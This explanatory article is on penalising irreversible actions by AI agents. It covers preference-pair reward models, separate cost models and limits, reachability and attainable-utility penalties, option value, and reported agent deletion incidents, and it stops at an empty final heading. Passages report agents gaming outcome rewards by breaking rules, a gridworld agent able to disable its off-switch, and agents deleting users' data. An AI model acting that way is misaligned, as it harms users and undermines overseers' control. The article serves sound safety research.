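# Separate cost models and single preference scales for penalising irreversible actions by AI agents

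## How agents are trained from comparisons and scores

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. People use agents to tidy file systems, make payments and repair live software, and some of these actions can be permanent, such as deleting a folder that has no backup. Developers therefore want agents to avoid irreversible actions. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or if restoring it would take effort or expense out of proportion to the task.

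Training is one of the main ways to discourage irreversible actions by AI agents, and developers can set it up in two broad ways. They can rank all behaviour on one preference scale, where a reckless deletion counts against the agent in the same way as a wrong answer or a rude message. Or they can score harm separately, then apply a penalty for it or set a limit on it. The two approaches differ in what the training data records about harm and in how the training procedure uses that record.

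### Agents, policies and trajectories

Most current agents are language models running in a loop. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents trained at Microsoft Research. At each step, the model receives an observation containing the user's request, the history so far and any tool outputs. It writes a plan and then picks an action: a tool call, a refusal or a final answer. A tool call produces the next observation, while a refusal or a final answer ends the run. The full record of observations and actions on one task is called a trajectory.

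A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat whose policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. In a language-model agent, the policy is the trained model itself. Because the model samples its actions, the same request can lead to a harmless trajectory one time and a disastrous one the next. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probability of each action under the policy and of each response from the environment. Training changes only the action probabilities, since the developer can't control how the environment responds, such as what a disk does when it receives a delete command.

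Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its average reward. The reward is a number assigned to behaviour, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how to assign it.

### An agent with a full disk

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, quotes a test task in which a user with an almost full disk asks an agent to delete files and free as much space as possible. The task comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. The request is not malicious, and an agent has no reason to refuse it, but it is dangerous because the user doesn't say that important files should be kept. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that all of them typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering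 information.

Reduce the task to two options and give them invented numbers. The agent can act at once and delete whatever looks disposable. That is worth 10 units to the user, but with probability q it also destroys data worth 10,000 units, of which no copy exists. Or the agent can check first, by listing the files and asking which ones matter. The delay costs the user a little, so checking is worth 9 units, and it is safe. On average, then:

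value of acting at once = 10 − 10,000 × q

value of checking first = 9

Acting at once is better than checking only if 10 − 10,000q is greater than 9, so q must be below 1 in 10,000. On average, acting at once is worth 9.9 units at a risk of 1 in 100,000, zero at 1 in 1,000, and minus 90 at 1 in 100.

In the middle case, where q is 1 in 1,000, an agent that acts at once does better than the careful agent by one unit in about 999 runs out of 1,000. In the remaining run it destroys 10,000 units. The careful agent therefore finishes the thousand tasks 9,000 units ahead, but someone who watched only a few dozen runs would probably conclude that acting at once is better.

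The calculation assumes that the agent knows q, but a real agent has at best clues to it, such as file names and dates. The calculation also treats a single loss of 10,000 units as no worse than 10,000 separate losses of one unit. An owner whose business would not survive the single large loss could reasonably ask for a stricter threshold than 1 in 10,000.

### Preference pairs

The disk example gives a value for every possible trajectory, but few users could write these values down. Comparing two trajectories is much easier, which is why so much training starts from preference pairs, each made up of two responses or trajectories and a label for which is better.

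In the original form of the method, a human annotator sees two responses to the same request and picks the one they prefer. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. He estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and a label from a strong AI model less than a cent, so AI models now do much of the labelling. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased.

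The winning item in a pair only has to be preferred to the other one, so it can still be bad. If both trajectories on the disk task delete the user's photographs, one of them still wins, perhaps because its closing message is more polite.

Researchers have produced the labels for agents in quite different ways. Agarwal and colleagues run the agent four times on the same task and show an AI judge all six pairs of the resulting trajectories. For each pair, the judge picks the "safer and more appropriate" trajectory or declares a tie. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so each trajectory ends with a score between 0 and 3. They prefer this to scoring trajectories one at a time, which would require someone to write an absolute standard that holds across very different tasks and tools.

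Plaut instead built pairs from individual scores. He collected 3,888 trajectories by running 27 models on all 144 ToolEmu tasks, and had AI evaluators score each one from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. He paired two trajectories on the same task if their scores differed by at least 2 on the chosen measure, which was safety, helpfulness or the average of the two.

A third source of labels is the outcome of the task. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a simulated environment that researchers can reset to an earlier state. After the agent reaches some point in a task, they try different next actions from there, run each version to its end, and use a program to check which one succeeded. This produced 1,150 pairs. These labels are more reliable than a judge's opinion, but the method wouldn't work on a user's own disk because it can't be reset in the same way.

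### From pairs to a reward model

A preference pair compares only two responses or trajectories. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, which estimates how good a response or trajectory is. They usually start with a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number.

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. In words: the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between A's score and B's score, and it rises from near 0 to near 1 as that difference grows. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

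P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that A is preferred, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. The labels don't record how bad the worse item was.

The formula works for trajectories as well as single replies. *RENEW* (2026) states it for trajectory segments and adds a label for ties. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides pairs of chosen and rejected trajectories for training reward models that take an entire multi-step, multi-tool record as input.

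### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model is ready, training repeats three steps. The policy responds to a batch of requests, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

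The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy trained too hard against it drifts towards outputs that score well and are bad. The standard remedy is to subtract a second term from the reward:

average reward − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The distance is a statistical measure called KL divergence, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the model that training began with. This term is often called a penalty, and it applies to any change from that model, whether the change is harmful or beneficial.

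Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Plaut and the *Davinci-Tool* project both used it.

These methods were developed around chat, where, as Lambert points out, one prompt and one response make a complete episode and the response doesn't determine the next prompt. When an agent acts, however, each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one, and a single score for the whole trajectory may have to cover a dozen tool calls, only one of which is harmful.

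### Training on checkable outcomes

Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known value or by running tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check as the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. This method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and it suits agents well because many of their tasks end in a state that a program can inspect.

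The weakness of this method for penalising irreversible actions is that it checks the end state and ignores the steps taken to reach it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of agents that call banks on a customer's behalf. An agent that skips a required authentication step, or calls someone who has asked not to be called, may well resolve the dispute faster, so breaking the rules can raise the apparent success rate. When Li and Shi trained small models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with outcome rewards alone, the models learned the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every episode.

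Li and Shi and Agarwal and colleagues both use group-relative training, a common method in which the policy makes several attempts at the same task. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all attempts score the same, the scores don't change the policy. Suppose the task is to free disk space, and four attempts all free enough, but one does so by deleting the only copy of the user's tax records. A check that measures only free space gives all four a 1, so training doesn't make the destructive attempt less likely.

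A better check would also look for the tax records, but someone would have to decide in advance which losses count and by how much. The designs below are meant to solve that problem in a general way.

### One scale, a price or a limit

The first design uses a single preference scale, where one score ranks behaviour on everything at once, including harm. The judge in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments works this way because it combines "safer" and "more appropriate" into one verdict, as does Plaut's version that averages safety and helpfulness. The scale can also come from a hand-written reward instead of comparisons. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a reward that ranks trajectories highest if they finish the job with ordinary tools, accepts turning to a risky tool after a real attempt with the ordinary ones, and gives the heaviest penalty for using the risky tool straight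 away.

In the second design, a separate cost model scores only how harmful a response or trajectory is. The policy is trained to maximise R − λC, where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is a fixed weight on harm. On the disk task, if C is 10,000 when the data is lost, a weight of 1 reproduces the break-even point of 1 in 10,000. A weight of 0.1 moves it to 1 in 1,000, so the agent should accept ten times the risk. The cost need not come from a trained model. Li and Shi use a set of rules that checks each action and penalises any offending action, such as a destructive command, by a fixed amount.

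The third design keeps the separate harm score but replaces the weight on it with a limit. The policy maximises R while keeping its average harm score at or below that limit. If the limit is 1 unit per task, a policy of always acting at once breaks it whenever q exceeds 1 in 10,000. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to language models that write chat answers, and *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a related design to models that control robots. In both, training enforces the limit through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the harm score that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

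Whether to measure harm separately is a different choice from what to do with the measurement. People often treat the two as one when they group the second and third designs as "constrained" or "safe" training and contrast them with ordinary preference training. Dai and colleagues used their cost model both with a limit and with fixed weights, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) falls between these uses. It keeps the cost model but replaces the adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch passes a threshold. Plaut's averaged version measures harm separately but discards the separate measurement before training begins.

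A limit on harm needs a separate harm score, because a low score on a single scale could mean either a destroyed database or a merely useless answer. A separate harm score can be used without a limit. So if an experiment finds that a cost model with a limit beats a single preference scale, the result alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from the separate score, the limit or both. Dai and colleagues ran a comparison for each change, testing the separate score against a single overall preference from annotators and the limit against fixed weights on harm.

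## What makes an action irreversible and how much it should count

Deleting a folder that has no backup is clearly irreversible, but it is harder to judge a sent email, a refunded payment, or a deleted folder whose backup is on a server the agent can't reach. Applying the definition of an irreversible action to these cases requires deciding who must be able to restore the earlier state and how fully they must restore it.

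In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can already write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sort AI agents' tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
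|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all the conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
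| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or anything else beyond recall or compensation | Never act without explicit permission |

R4 actions are irreversible by any standard. R3 actions are irreversible when the effort of recovery is out of proportion to the task, as it often is for a small errand. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive. It also distinguishes the agent's memory from the outside world. A developer can always roll back the memory by cutting off the later part of the conversation, but that doesn't restore deleted files.

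### Five test cases

The same command to delete a file is R1 if the backup is complete and the agent can restore it unaided, R3 if only an administrator can restore it, and R4 if there is no backup. Restoring even a good backup may destroy work that someone has done since. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file and a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, then restored the copy saved before both. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file that they tried. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept it.

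An email to someone outside the organisation is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. A leaked contract and a lunch invitation sent to the wrong supplier are therefore both R4.

A refundable payment is R2. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, scores actions from 0 to 1 by how fully they can be undone. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that can only be compensated for loses a fraction for whatever isn't recovered, and an external side effect scores 0. With a full weight of 1 and a deduction of 5%, the payment would score 0.95. That may be too high if the payment left the account empty for a week and the owner missed a rent payment, because a refund doesn't undo the missed rent.

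Publishing a password is a disclosure and therefore R4. But the owner can change the password, which makes the published one useless. If nobody has used it by then, the disclosure is permanent but does almost no harm.

Deleting data because the user asked is as permanent as deleting it by mistake. A user who wants private records gone would be unhappy to find a recoverable copy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the task.

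### Severity, rarity and authorisation

Severity is the amount of harm an action does, which can be high or low whether or not the action is permanent. A lunch invitation sent to the wrong person is permanent but trivial. An agent that takes a large online shop offline for an afternoon does serious harm, even though an engineer can bring the shop back with a restart.

An action is catastrophic if its harm is very large compared with the value of the task, whether or not anyone can undo it. A loss can therefore be catastrophic without being large in absolute terms. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes when its task was only to renumber pages. In public policy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) also separates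 irreversible harm from catastrophic harm, proposing a different precautionary principle for each.

Rarity depends on the agent's policy and the situations the agent encounters. On the disk task, the probability q of destroying valuable data might be 1 in 100 for one agent and 1 in 100,000 for another, but the loss is equally permanent in both cases. Reversibility is also separate from authorisation. A user can authorise an R4 deletion, and an agent can do something unauthorised that anyone could reverse, such as renaming a folder it was told to leave alone.

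These classes are hard to assign by hand. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them with AI assistance. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. One coauthor approving AI suggestions is a weak check on accuracy, but the mismatches are still informative. Some came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

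Whether an action can be undone also depends on small details of the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor came back in none of the three. This dependence on details is also a problem for rules that flag destructive commands by name.

### Which states can the agent still reach?

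Nobody can label every state that an agent might disturb, so some researchers have tried to compute irreversibility from the environment itself. Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The obvious way to measure deviation is by whether the agent can get back to the baseline. That works badly, because the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access over all possible states, a measure they call relative reachability:

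penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is the highest probability any policy has of ever reaching s from x. Other versions reduce R when reaching s takes many steps.

Suppose a disk holds three irreplaceable files, each either present or gone, which gives eight possible states. While all the files exist, the agent can reach all eight, since it can delete any combination. Once it loses one file, it can reach only the four states without that file. The penalty is the share of states it can no longer reach, which is 4/8, or 0.5. Losing two files gives 0.75 and losing all three gives 0.875. If the agent could restore the files from a backup, every state would stay within reach and the penalty would be zero.

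So the measure reflects permanence well but size only partly. On a larger disk, the same arithmetic gives 0.999 for losing ten files and barely more for losing a thousand. The result is also the same whether the files are tax records or old thumbnails. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states far more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. But people would then have to put a value on harm, which was the original difficulty. The exact measure also takes too much computation to use outside gridworlds, the small simulated grids in which they tested it.

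The choice of baseline also creates problems. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both behaviours. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

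### Which goals can the agent still pursue?

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do on each one. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

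Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, adds up how much an action changes the value the agent could attain on each of several extra goals, compared with doing nothing. It divides this sum by the total value attainable after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts that from the reward. Suppose the extra goals are to print a photo album, file a tax return and edit a video, each worth 1 while the necessary files exist. Deleting the photographs reduces the album's value to 0, so the penalty is 1/3 before weighting. With the default λ of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.22 units of reward.

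This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify what counts as damage. In the gridworld experiments, the extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid being shut down without penalty, since staying switched on makes its other goals easier to achieve. But the agent is then penalised for useful changes too. Freeing disk space makes many goals easier, so the agent would be penalised for it even when the user wanted it done. A more basic objection is that the method measures what the agent can still do, while the harm falls on other people. An email that ruins its sender's reputation may leave the agent's abilities unchanged.

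Delayed effects are another weakness. A version that learned without a model of its environment failed a test in which it could disable its own off-switch. In a simplified form of that test, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, while comparing the outcome with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250. The weight λ also needs to be set carefully, because the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of score and adjusts λ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

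### Learning reversibility from experience

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent returns to the state in which it took the action. The degree is 1 if some policy guarantees a return and 0 if no policy makes one possible.

"There Is No Turning Back" uses the order of events to estimate the probability that an agent will return to a state after taking an action, since computing it exactly is hard. A classifier is trained on shuffled pairs of observations from the same trajectory to predict which came first. If the agent moves freely between two states, the classifier can only guess. If one state always comes before the other, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The paper proves that the estimate is at least half the probability of return under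 the agent's current policy, so an estimate near zero is good evidence that the agent rarely returns.

In one experiment, the agent had to cross a simulated lawn where stepping on the grass permanently spoiled it. The researchers first trained the estimator on the trajectories of a randomly moving agent. They then trained a new agent with a filter that rejected any action whose estimated reversibility was below 0.2. This agent learned to reach its goal without once stepping on the grass during training. However, the random agent had already spoiled plenty of grass while generating the estimator's training data, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so on a company's live server.

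The estimator can also treat an agent's habit as a constraint of the environment. If an agent always reads its email before opening the calendar, its behaviour suggests that the opposite order is impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by relying on agents whose behaviour varies and changes as they learn. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method compares events only within a fixed time window, so it can miss reversals that take longer, and that its single threshold needs retuning for each environment. A larger limitation for setting penalties is that the score doesn't measure the value of what is lost, so permanently deleting a temporary file and permanently deleting a customer database both score 0.

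### Why permanence can cost more than the loss itself

Economists studied irreversibility through decisions such as whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it while people learn more about its value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate article that year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out a simple two-period version in which development is permanent and the uncertainty is resolved at the start of the second period.

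The disk task has the same structure if one folder takes up nearly all the space, so that the agent can only delete it or keep it. Deleting it now is worth 10 units, deleting it after a delay is worth 9, and keeping it is worth 0. Let the chance that the folder holds data worth 10,000 units be 1 in 2,000. The average loss from deletion is then 5 units. If nobody is going to learn anything more about the folder, the values are:

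delete now = 10 − 5 = 5

delete later = 9 − 5 = 4

keep = 0

Deleting now is the best choice. But suppose the owner will answer a question about the folder during the delay. In 1,999 cases out of 2,000 the folder turns out to be junk, and the agent deletes it for 9 units. In the remaining case the agent keeps it, for 0 units:

wait for the answer = 9 × 1,999/2,000 = 8.9955

Waiting is now better than deleting at once by 3.9955 units (8.9955 − 5). This difference is the option value, which is the average result of choosing after learning minus the best average result of choosing without learning. A permanent deletion gives up this value, in addition to the average loss of 5 units already in the calculation. A designer who penalises the agent only for the average loss will train it to delete too soon.

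If restoration were free and reliable, the agent could delete the folder now, wait for the answer and restore the folder if necessary. The delete command would then be worth 10 × 1,999/2,000, or 9.995 units, compared with 5 units without a working undo.

Adding 4 units to the harm score of every permanent deletion would be a mistake, though. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that option value corrects a comparison that left out the chance to learn, and is not a separate component of what something is worth. An agent that trains on complete trajectories, including some in which it asks the owner, can already learn that waiting is worth 8.9955 and deleting is worth 5. For that agent, the extra 4 units would count the advantage of waiting twice.

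The correction also disappears if waiting brings no information, as Fisher stresses. Waiting can also have permanent effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't easily reverse the warming that happens while they wait. An agent faces a similar problem if it pauses for permission while an intruder copies a database.

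The size of option value varies a lot in practice. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating ordinary values correctly, such as the forests' benefits to other countries. For agents, this suggests that estimating the loss itself deserves at least as much effort as estimating an extra penalty for permanence.

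Some permanent losses don't fit the calculation well. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is trivially irreversible because time runs one way. He reserves the word for the loss of option value and the loss of qualitatively distinctive things, such as a species. Losing the only copy of a family's photographs belongs to the second kind. The owner might accept 10,000 units in compensation and still have nothing resembling the photographs, and no further information would change that.

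### Three accidents

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool, wiped the database of the company PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent then apologised. Mallett wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor; a separate company, Anysphere, developed it. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), a Spanish account of what appears to be the same accident, describes the data loss as temporary and partly blames questionable cloud infrastructure.

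If the data did come back, the deletion was severe but not irreversible. It would still be R3 if recovery depended on someone outside the company. If the infrastructure was partly at fault, penalising the agent addresses only part of the problem.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds but describes the deletion as alleged. The number of files is a poor guide to the harm, because a developer can download 48,000 files of standard code libraries again in minutes, while a single file may hold a year of work.

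Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped months of work on a finished season. If the raw footage survives, editors can re-edit the season. That would be a kind of restoration, but the work involved would be far out of proportion to almost any task the agent could have been doing on the server.

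None of these reports helps to estimate q, because news stories cover the runs that went wrong and nobody publishes how many similar runs ended without damage.

### Testing a design for size, permanence and rarity

Whether an agent should act at once or check first depends on how large, how permanent and how rare the possible harm is. We can test each factor in the disk task by changing one number and seeing whether the design would train the agent differently. Checking first is always worth 9 units.

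The test for size keeps q at 1 in 1,000, with no backup, and varies the value of the data at risk. If the data is worth 100 units, acting at once is worth 9.9 units on average, so the agent should act. If the data is worth 10,000 units, acting at once is worth 0 on average, so the agent should check first. A design fails the test if its training signal is the same in both cases.

The test for permanence keeps the data at 10,000 units and q at 1 in 1,000, and adds a backup. Acting at once is worth 9.98 if the agent can restore everything for 20 units, and 0 without the backup. A design based only on the command, or only on how much data disappeared, can't distinguish these cases.

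Rarity is the hardest to test, because the training data may contain no examples of the accident. With 10,000 units at stake and no backup, the agent should act at once if q, the chance of an accident, is 1 in 100,000. If q is 1 in 5,000, acting at once is worth 8, so the agent should check first. But at that rate, a dataset of 3,888 trajectories, the number Plaut collected, would have a 46% chance of containing no accidents.

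## What a pairwise comparison records about severity

An agent trained on preference pairs learns about harm from labels that mark which of two items is better. How much the agent can learn from these labels about the size of a harm depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### The loss and its gradient

In one preference pair, the spelling pair, two closing messages are identical except that one misspells a word. In another, the deletion pair, one trajectory on the disk task asks before deleting anything, and the other destroys data worth 10,000 units. Nearly everyone would prefer the correctly spelt message and the trajectory that asks.

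To fit the Bradley–Terry model, developers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to the recorded labels and reverse the sign, so that a smaller total means a better fit. With m for the margin, here the preferred item's score minus the other item's score, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the margin grows:

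gradient = −1 / (1 + e^m)

The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two rewards equals the probability the reward model gives to the wrong label, so training adjusts the model more on pairs it gets wrong than on pairs it gets right.

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
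| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If an untrained reward model ranks both pairs the wrong way round, each with a margin of −1, the loss is 1.313 and the gradient 0.731 for both the spelling pair and the deletion pair. Recording the strength of the preference doesn't help if the formula ignores it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tabulates the standard loss for pairs whose annotators also noted how much better the winner was, and at a margin of −1 the loss is 1.3133 for both weak and strong preferences.

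*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores can reproduce every observed win rate, training finds the closest fit, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data. A dataset with a thousand spelling pairs and one deletion pair therefore gives spelling a thousand times the weight of deletion.

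### What "symmetric" means

The Bradley–Terry model is symmetric between the two items in a comparison. Swapping them only reverses the sign of the margin, and the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A add up to 1. The loss also treats all subjects alike, and this is the symmetry that matters for harm. Two pairs with the same margin produce the same loss and gradient, whether they concern spelling or lost data.

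A wrong ranking adds more loss than a right one with a margin of the same size. The loss is 1.313 at a margin of −1 and 0.313 at a margin of +1. The two pairs can also have different margins after training, with a larger one for the deletion pair if raters agree about it more often.

Two comparisons with equal gradients with respect to the margin can still change the model by different amounts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the change to the model's parameters also depends on how differently the model represents the two items. When the representations are similar, the update is weak even if the model ranks the items wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the two items in safety pairs were far apart in the model's representation, while those in reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single logical error, were close together and produced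 the weakest updates.

This could make agents less safe. Two trajectories may be identical except for one folder name in a delete command, so misranking them could change the model less than misranking two messages in different styles. Xie and colleagues correct for the distance by rescaling each pair's loss, which improved results on the reasoning pairs by more than 5%. The size of an update then depends mainly on the ranking error, so training comes closer to treating pairs equally but gains no information about severity.

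The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the margins unchanged, so no score marks the boundary between acceptable and harmful behaviour.

### Why near-unanimous agreement isn't enough

If many raters label the same pair, the best-fitting margin depends only on the share p who prefer the better item:

margin = log(p / (1 − p))

If 99% of raters prefer the better item in both the spelling pair and the deletion pair, both margins are about 4.6. If agreement on the deletion pair rises to 99.99%, its margin only doubles, to 9.2. A margin ten thousand times as large as 4.6 would require, on average, one dissenter per N raters, where N has almost 20,000 digits.

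Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point by comparing an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would almost always reject both, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat correcting them as equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. The developer then can't measure an agreement rate for that pair, and the reward model has to generalise from similar ones. Even with 10,000 raters per pair, 99.99% agreement would produce only one dissenter on average.

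Raters also make careless mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. They assumed that 10% of answers were random. A random answer is right half the time, so this assumption limits agreement to 95%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.9 in the ordinary formula. Their adjusted formula allows larger margins, but it predicts 95% agreement for margins of both 10 and 10,000, so we can't tell from the labels which is right.

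Very high agreement can make other predictions unstable too. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options, A, B and C, where C is terrible and raters prefer B to C 98% of the time. If the model predicts that raters prefer A to C 98.01% of the time, it rates A and B about equally. If it predicts 99.99%, the predicted chance of preferring A to B jumps to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A disastrous trajectory is therefore a poor reference point for comparing two acceptable ones, because a tiny error in how often people reject the disaster can change which of the other two ranks higher.

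### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

A different formula wouldn't solve the problem, because the labels themselves lack the necessary information. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons, however many, is guaranteed to select the model its developer most prefers for every possible set of available models and every possible preference.

The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Here it is with agents:

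1. Training can produce only two agents. The first asks before deleting files but misspells a word in its report on another task. The second deletes files at once but spells everything correctly.
2. Two developers agree on each task taken separately. Both prefer asking to deleting at once, and both prefer correct spelling.
3. They disagree about how much the tasks matter. One developer's users keep irreplaceable files, so this developer wants the first agent. The other's users keep only disposable test files and publish the reports, so this developer wants the second agent.
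4. Each comparison concerns a single task, so the two developers give identical labels.
5. The algorithm receives the same labels and the same two agents in both cases, so it returns the same agent. One of the developers gets the wrong one.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, each an improvement worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

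The theorem concerns trade-offs across prompts and doesn't show that comparisons give the wrong ranking within a prompt. If training could produce an agent that both asks and spells correctly, both developers would choose it, and neither would need to say which task mattered more. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how often training has to worsen the answer to one prompt to improve the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. This suggests trade-offs are common, although a higher loss on a pair doesn't always mean the model writes a worse answer.

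The theorem is also about the worst case, so an algorithm can still choose correctly for many developers, for example when all the improvements are similarly important. All the labels come from one developer's preferences, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between raters.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that these preferences meet four standard conditions from economics: they cover every pair of models, contain no cycles, change continuously with probability, and don't depend on options common to both sides. These assumptions don't weaken the impossibility result, because an algorithm that fails on preferences meeting the conditions also fails on any larger set that includes them. The assumptions matter more for the converse result, that an algorithm can find the best model with enough willingness-to-pay labels. Continuity implies that a developer would accept a small enough chance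 of any disaster in return for some benefit. Someone who wouldn't risk the family photographs at any probability violates this condition, and their preference can't be expressed as a finite number of units.

### Can disagreement reveal severity?

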